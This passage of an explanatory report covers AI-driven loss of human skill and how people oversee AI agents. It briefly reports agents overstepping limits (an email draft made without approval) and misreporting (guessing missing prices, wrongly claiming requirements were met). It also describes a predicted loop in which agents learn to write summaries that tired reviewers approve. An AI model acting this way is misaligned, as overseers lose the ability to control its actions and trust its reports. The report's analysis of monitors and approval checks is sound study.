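Most of the extra time goes on the doubtful answers, so the value of the redesign depends on whether the assistant expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong. If its 20 doubtful answers include 7 of the 10 errors, staff spend less than 6 minutes per error looking them up. If it expresses doubt at random, the 20 answers will include only about 2 errors, at 20 minutes each. In the first case, looking up the other 80 answers would take 160 minutes for the last 3 errors, or 53 minutes each, which may still be worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone.

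Staff also have to use the time to check doubtful answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent only about 11 to 23 seconds longer on answers that expressed doubt, which is rarely enough to look something up properly. Before adopting the new version, the clinic should test both versions on questions with known answers. It should count both the errors staff catch and the correct answers they reject, since 13 of the 20 doubtful answers are correct.

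## Loss of skill among people who work with AI

Bainbridge warned that operators would lose their skill while a machine did their work. The same worry now covers doctors, programmers and students, but people use "losing skill" for three different things. Take clerks who check insurance claims with an AI's help:

| What happens | Example | What study could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | An experienced clerk can no longer spot a false claim unaided | Test people unaided before they get the AI and again after long use, alongside similar people who never get it |
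| Never acquiring it | A new clerk who has always had the AI never learns to spot one | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the AI, then test them all without it |
| Not using it while the aid is present | A clerk could spot a false claim but leaves the looking to the AI | Compare the same people's work with and without the AI, and record what they check |

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the term *deskilling* for the loss of a skill that someone once had. This is also the simplest of the three problems to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. A clerk who never learned the job needs teaching, and one who doesn't bother to check the AI's work needs a reason to do so.

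*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring a "skilling effect", defined as how well people decide once the aid is gone minus how well they would have decided if they had never had it. Suppose two groups of clerks each catch 70% of false claims at the start. A year later, the clerks who used AI catch 66% without it, while those who never had it catch 74%. The skilling effect is −8 percentage points, of which four are skill the AI users lost and four are skill they failed to gain. Separating the two requires the test at the start.

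### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost anyone. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off various parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

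The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted well. When they flew an arrival by hand using the basic instruments, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. On autopilot, they missed 4 speeds and 1 altitude, but these differences could be due to chance.

They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they navigated without the computer, seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they had to break off the landing by at least two nautical miles, and only one pilot finished without a significant error. The experimenters also made one altimeter give false readings and disabled the warning for that fault. Every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, even though the cockpit had a working one.

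Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once, so the experiment can't show how good they used to be. All 16 remembered thorough training in the older way of navigating, so loss of skill is the likely explanation for any weakness in it. Three pilots did not recall such training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings and may never have had that skill.

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did have a baseline. It trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, but the similar pattern makes it more believable that automation has this effect on pilots who still fly every week.

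### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to doctors' unaided work when four Polish centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

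In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without AI. The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The fall in detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, midway through the study. This freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates fell the most, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The study also had no comparison centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway.

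The rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than before the system was introduced. If the AI helped at all, this suggests that the patients had changed or that doctors were looking less carefully even with its help. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already made worse.

Critics object that two other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for one of these measures, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the main result. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, stayed the same, so if the doctors were missing more growths, they were mostly missing the less dangerous ones.

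Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got into the habit of searching less hard and kept it on days without AI.

Two later publications found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

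| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement is misleading, because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The measure also excludes small polyps, the kind the Polish doctors may have been missing.

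Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this explanation. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in examinations without AI did not decline. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss. Together, the three studies don't establish that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill, though a modest effect remains possible.

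### Learning a task with AI

Beginners are easier to study than experts because a researcher can randomly assign some of them to learn with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment for the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chatbot that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

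The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, because some spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot, and this difference could be due to chance.

How people used the chatbot went with very different results:

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
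|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked it only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners. The main comparison is sound, but it concerns a skill that nobody had at the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

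In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on fractions, a skill most adults have already learned. Participants solved problems with or without a chatbot that had the answers, and then did three more without it. In the first experiment, those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped more of them than the other group, which solved 74%.

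That gap is probably an overestimate. To stay in the analysis, participants had to solve at least three of the earlier problems, and the chatbot could do that for them, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. A second experiment replaced this requirement with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while people who copied answers missed much of that practice. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had got used to quick help had little reason to make an effort.

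Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to elite contests. Perhaps these programmers used AI differently, but programmers who were losing interest may also have turned to AI more.

### Thinking less while the AI is there

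Surveys provide some evidence about people who have a skill but don't use it. In a 2025 survey on critical thinking by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin caution that such surveys are observational and may not capture AI's causal effects.

Self-reports can show how the work feels to people and which parts of it they hand over, but not whether the result got worse or whether the person could still do the job alone. A manager who spends less effort on a routine memo may be saving that effort for a harder one, and people may choose AI for tasks they already considered unimportant.

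People sometimes notice that they are learning less. In the programming experiment, the group without AI reported having learned more and scored higher on the quiz. But someone who has used AI for years has no recent unaided work to compare with. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their skills would have to be tested to show an actual loss.

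### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some skills matter less as technology improves. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the outcome was good only because the technology improved enough to deal with its own complications.

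The same may be happening in coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, novices in the subject succeeded 15% of the time, while people with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded 28% to 33% of the time.

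An AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic, which sells the agent, could not see whether the code worked later. Usage records also show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones, a gap described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). An accountant who directs the agent well probably learned accounting without it, but future accountants may not.

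There is some evidence that AI can teach, but it is thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. With so few doctors and no random assignment, the difference could easily come from the doctors themselves. In the larger Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI but showed no lasting gain.

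An employer deciding which skills to protect could ask whether people need each skill to check the AI's work or to do the job when the AI fails. For example, pilots rarely have to navigate a 747 without the computer, but the skill is essential when they do.

### What might preserve skill

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the aid. The 1971 results suggest that people need to practise thinking skills more often than manual skills. Practice also has to cover the kinds of failure people will face. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

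Simulators let people practise rare failures safely. Casner and colleagues think there is good evidence that even computer-based simulators could maintain the mental skills of flying, but they did not test this themselves. They also suggest that pilots could keep their skills by following closely what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits this suggestion, but easily distracted pilots might have made those errors anyway. However, Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

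*Rotation* between aided and unaided work has even less support. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies come closest to testing it, because doctors in both performed examinations with and without AI during the same period. Unaided detection fell in only one of the studies, and neither compared mixed use with constant use.

Tools that give hints or ask questions before they answer have the best evidence for preventing loss of skill. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams taken without it. Another group used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that the hints removed the harm completely, while Liu and colleagues describe the harm as only partly reduced. On either account, the tutor prevented harm more clearly than it improved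 learning. In Liu and colleagues' own study, participants who asked the chatbot mainly for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as people without AI, while those who asked mainly for answers solved 65%. This evidence is weaker because participants chose how to use the chatbot.

Anthropic points to learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT that aim to build understanding, but its experiment did not test them. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, might help for the same reason as hints, but the experiments described earlier measured the decisions people made with the AI, not what they could do afterwards.

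Making help slightly harder to get might also preserve people's skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked the AI for help more often when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. But people who were struggling may have asked more, so a higher price wouldn't necessarily have left them more skilled.

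Hint-giving tools suit students better than working professionals, who have a job to finish and can usually switch to a tool that just answers. A hospital could test other ways to preserve its doctors' skills. It would measure each doctor's unaided detection before installing the AI, then randomly assign some doctors to work without it for one week a month, others to attend simulator sessions, and the rest to use it all the time. A year later, it would test everyone unaided again on the same set of recorded examinations, so that differences between patients would not affect the results.

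## Human oversight of AI systems and agents

Oversight means watching an AI system and correcting, stopping or overruling it when needed. Unlike a person who takes advice from an AI, an overseer who does nothing lets the system's decision stand. For example, if a bank's AI only recommends whether to grant a loan, nothing happens until a loan officer decides, but if the AI grants loans itself under the officer's supervision, the money goes out unless the officer steps in.

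Approval prompts fall in between. A coding agent that asks permission before running a command waits for an answer, as an adviser would. But it may ask a hundred times a day about steps the user would never have thought of, and clicking "yes" is the quickest way to get the work done.

### What an overseer needs

Suppose that an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and a bookkeeper oversees it. A fraudster emails the agent, posing as a supplier with new bank details, and the agent prepares to send $40,000 to the wrong account. The bookkeeper can prevent this only if four conditions hold:

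| Condition | What it means here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what matters | The screen shows that the account number has changed | The screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount |
| Being able to judge it | The bookkeeper can find out whether the supplier really changed banks | Nobody has the supplier's phone number |
| Attending at the right moment | The bookkeeper notices this payment among 200 others | The last 150 payments were all fine, so the bookkeeper has stopped reading them |
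| Having the power and time to act | The bookkeeper can hold the payment | The money leaves within seconds |

All four conditions have to hold at once, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition held for 80% of bad payments, independently of the others, the bookkeeper would stop only about 41% of them (0.8⁴).

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They say an overseer needs power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The table has no row for intentions, but they matter because a bookkeeper whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly may notice the new account number and still approve the payment.

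### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written several of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system.

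The article also names a psychological effect, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system automatically or too much. Awareness alone probably won't help much, since reminders and training had only limited effects in Skitka's experiments. The clause would help more if developers responded by changing what overseers see than by adding a paragraph to the manual.

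Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers can follow to show that they comply.

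Even then, the article will not cover every agent. A coding assistant on a programmer's laptop, for example, is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument goes like this:

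1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. Experiments show that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. Having a person in place still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they could not otherwise defend.
4. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the person at the screen and not on the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

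Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification.

Defenders of oversight rules can dispute the second step, because people's performance depends on the information and tools they have, as it did for the pilots who could see how confident their icing aid was. This is a good reply to the claim that oversight can never work, but a weaker objection to Green's proposal to find out whether a particular arrangement works before relying on it.

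Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. Someone who is refused a benefit may need a person to listen to them, consider a fact missing from the file and take responsibility for the decision. An official who is poor at spotting statistical errors may still do this well. But that official is handling an appeal, and an agency could offer appeals without pretending that anyone checks each decision beforehand.

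Finally, without the rules, agencies might use the same algorithms anyway, and nobody would have the authority to stop them. This makes Green's third step hard to test, because we don't know which systems an agency would have rejected if it could not point to a human overseer. The evidence for the second step is much better.

Article 14 avoids part of the criticism because it puts duties on the developer as well as the overseer. But it does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

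### One dangerous command

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on oversight because they ask for permission often and leave detailed records. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Approving the command had no effect, because only the text had changed.

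The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check, in which an AI reviews each action before it runs, stopped 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers also stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check mistakenly let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

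Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent and published the test to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check as the default for many customers. The testers were not risking their own files, so people at work might read the prompts more carefully. If people who click quickly see more prompts, they would make up more of the later responses, which may partly explain the fall during sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

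These doubts make the exact figures uncertain, but 13.6% still doesn't look like adequate protection. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the automatic check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if only three in 100 deserved refusal. And people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with plans. Users can judge better than anyone else whether a plan is what they wanted, but judging a single command often requires them to work out its technical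 side effects in the middle of other work.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic published data on ordinary use in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

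Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the default setting at the time required approval for every action, and some people may have changed it only to suit their existing preferences. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it.

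The number of interruptions also doesn't show how often people catch an agent's mistakes. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the times when people should have interrupted and didn't.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses coding sessions from outside Anthropic, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they let it finish and then asked for corrections. Correcting the work afterwards is fine for code that a programmer can change back, but it would not help the bookkeeper, whose money has already gone.

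In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built with its models, people had some form of oversight over 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of actions in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

### Agents that don't let people intervene

Some products leave users little chance to act on what they notice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five that users could not easily redirect mid-task. Six others, built for businesses, could start a task when an email arrived or a database changed, and carry it out with no human involved.

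*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no way to set permissions for its remote browser, so they could not approve or refuse its actions there. Claude once created an email draft without asking under its "Needs approval" setting, because an automatic reviewer had approved the action. An unsent draft does no harm, but people who choose this setting will think they are seeing every action and may not look for the ones they missed.

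### Code that looks fine

A mistake in finished work is harder to find than a dangerous command that is there to read, because the reviewer first has to think of what might be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check in the other two but had a hidden defect, such as ignoring a requirement. The programmers knew the check covered only basic functions.

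They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done some checking:

| How far the programmers got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
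| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.)

The largest loss comes between the first two rows, where people checked the code but not the part with the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, programmers produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

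Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

The overall rate of 28 in 71 depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose, since the programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The tasks were also much smaller than real software projects. The programmers did better in the second half of the experiment, after seeing their results from the first, but practice could explain some of the improvement.

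People may have been more careful for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the older finding that people watch a machine closely after it fails and then relax.

### Checking an agent's work on the web

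An agent that uses a web browser leaves a long record of pages, clicks and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such a record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a research agent that shows its plan and each action.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

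Another trap in the task was that Washington residents pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then. The assumption was reasonable, but the other participants could not correct it because they didn't know about it.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. The ranking is tentative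 because each summary was used with different tasks, which may have differed in difficulty.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more pessimistically, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests. They then get less practice at judging the work themselves, lose skill and awareness, and depend on the shortcuts even more.

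Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent learns to write more of them, which makes careful review even harder.

The feedback loop is a prediction that nobody has yet observed in full, though evidence supports parts of it. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. But a decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep, and the survey can't show which problem led to the other. Evidence of lasting skill loss in experienced people is mixed, as the previous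 section described.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The programmers who improved in the second half of their experiment give the objection some support, though it lasted only six tasks.
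- *Better displays will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but no display can cure tiredness or supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks.
- *Better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences won't help if people prefer answers that make them less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changes to the job as well as the software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and keep reviewing separate from anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. They could also track whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees instead of improving oversight.

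### AI help for reviewers

Few people will read every line that an agent writes, but an AI can, so one AI could help people check another. The human reviewer then has to decide how far to rely on the helper, and may over-rely on it as with any other aid.

The third browser study bears on this. Twelve new participants judged the agent's finished answers, half of which were wrong, with either the ordinary display or a new one. The new display marked each requirement of the task with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared these marks by hand, to stand in for what software might produce. They followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Their results work out as follows:

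| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The help saved people time on the errors they caught, but it did not lead them to catch more. It also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could discourage them from rechecking those answers in real work. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had 12 participants.

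In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested over-reliance more directly by having people use an assistant to check whether AI-written statements were true. The assistant made people more accurate. But they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This matches the experiments on explanations described earlier, in which people did best with something they could check.

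AI helpers can also report problems that don't exist. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2024 with a model they had trained to criticise code. People working with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone, while catching a similar number of real ones. A person may therefore be useful for checking the problems an AI reports, even when the AI is better at finding them.

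Some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests for it. This can catch slips, but if the agent got the rule about refunds wrong, its test may contain the same error. A different model is a somewhat better checker, although the image-recognition research described earlier found that two programs tend to make more similar errors than a program and a person. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could instead point out which requirements the existing tests don't cover. Programmers would then know where to look, though they would still have to decide what the right result is.

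### Which checks to leave to people

People are best placed to make decisions that depend on what they want or on facts the AI doesn't have. Only the family knows whether it lives in Washington and which days it will visit the aquarium. An agent should therefore ask about such details, or list its assumptions with its answer, and let people review its plan before it starts.

Fixed limits can replace many of the other checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in 104 (59%) of their answers about giving agents more autonomy. One developer wanted to set what the agent could access and change "without having to supervise every action". An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even when its user is too tired to check its actions.

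An automatic check can handle dangers that are common enough to recognise, and pass only the suspicious cases to a person. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The check flags nine of those and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. The person then reads about 109 commands instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

But the tenth dangerous command runs without anyone seeing it. That may be acceptable if the user can undo the damage. But a person should have to approve irreversible actions, such as sending a large payment, even when the check has passed them, provided there are few enough to read properly. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

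An organisation that relies on human approval also needs to know whether the approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, as in the reliance drills described earlier.

The bookkeeper's employer could plant 20 payments with altered bank details over several months. If the bookkeeper caught only four, the employer could have the software hold the first payment to any new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. That would be a better response than another reminder to be careful.
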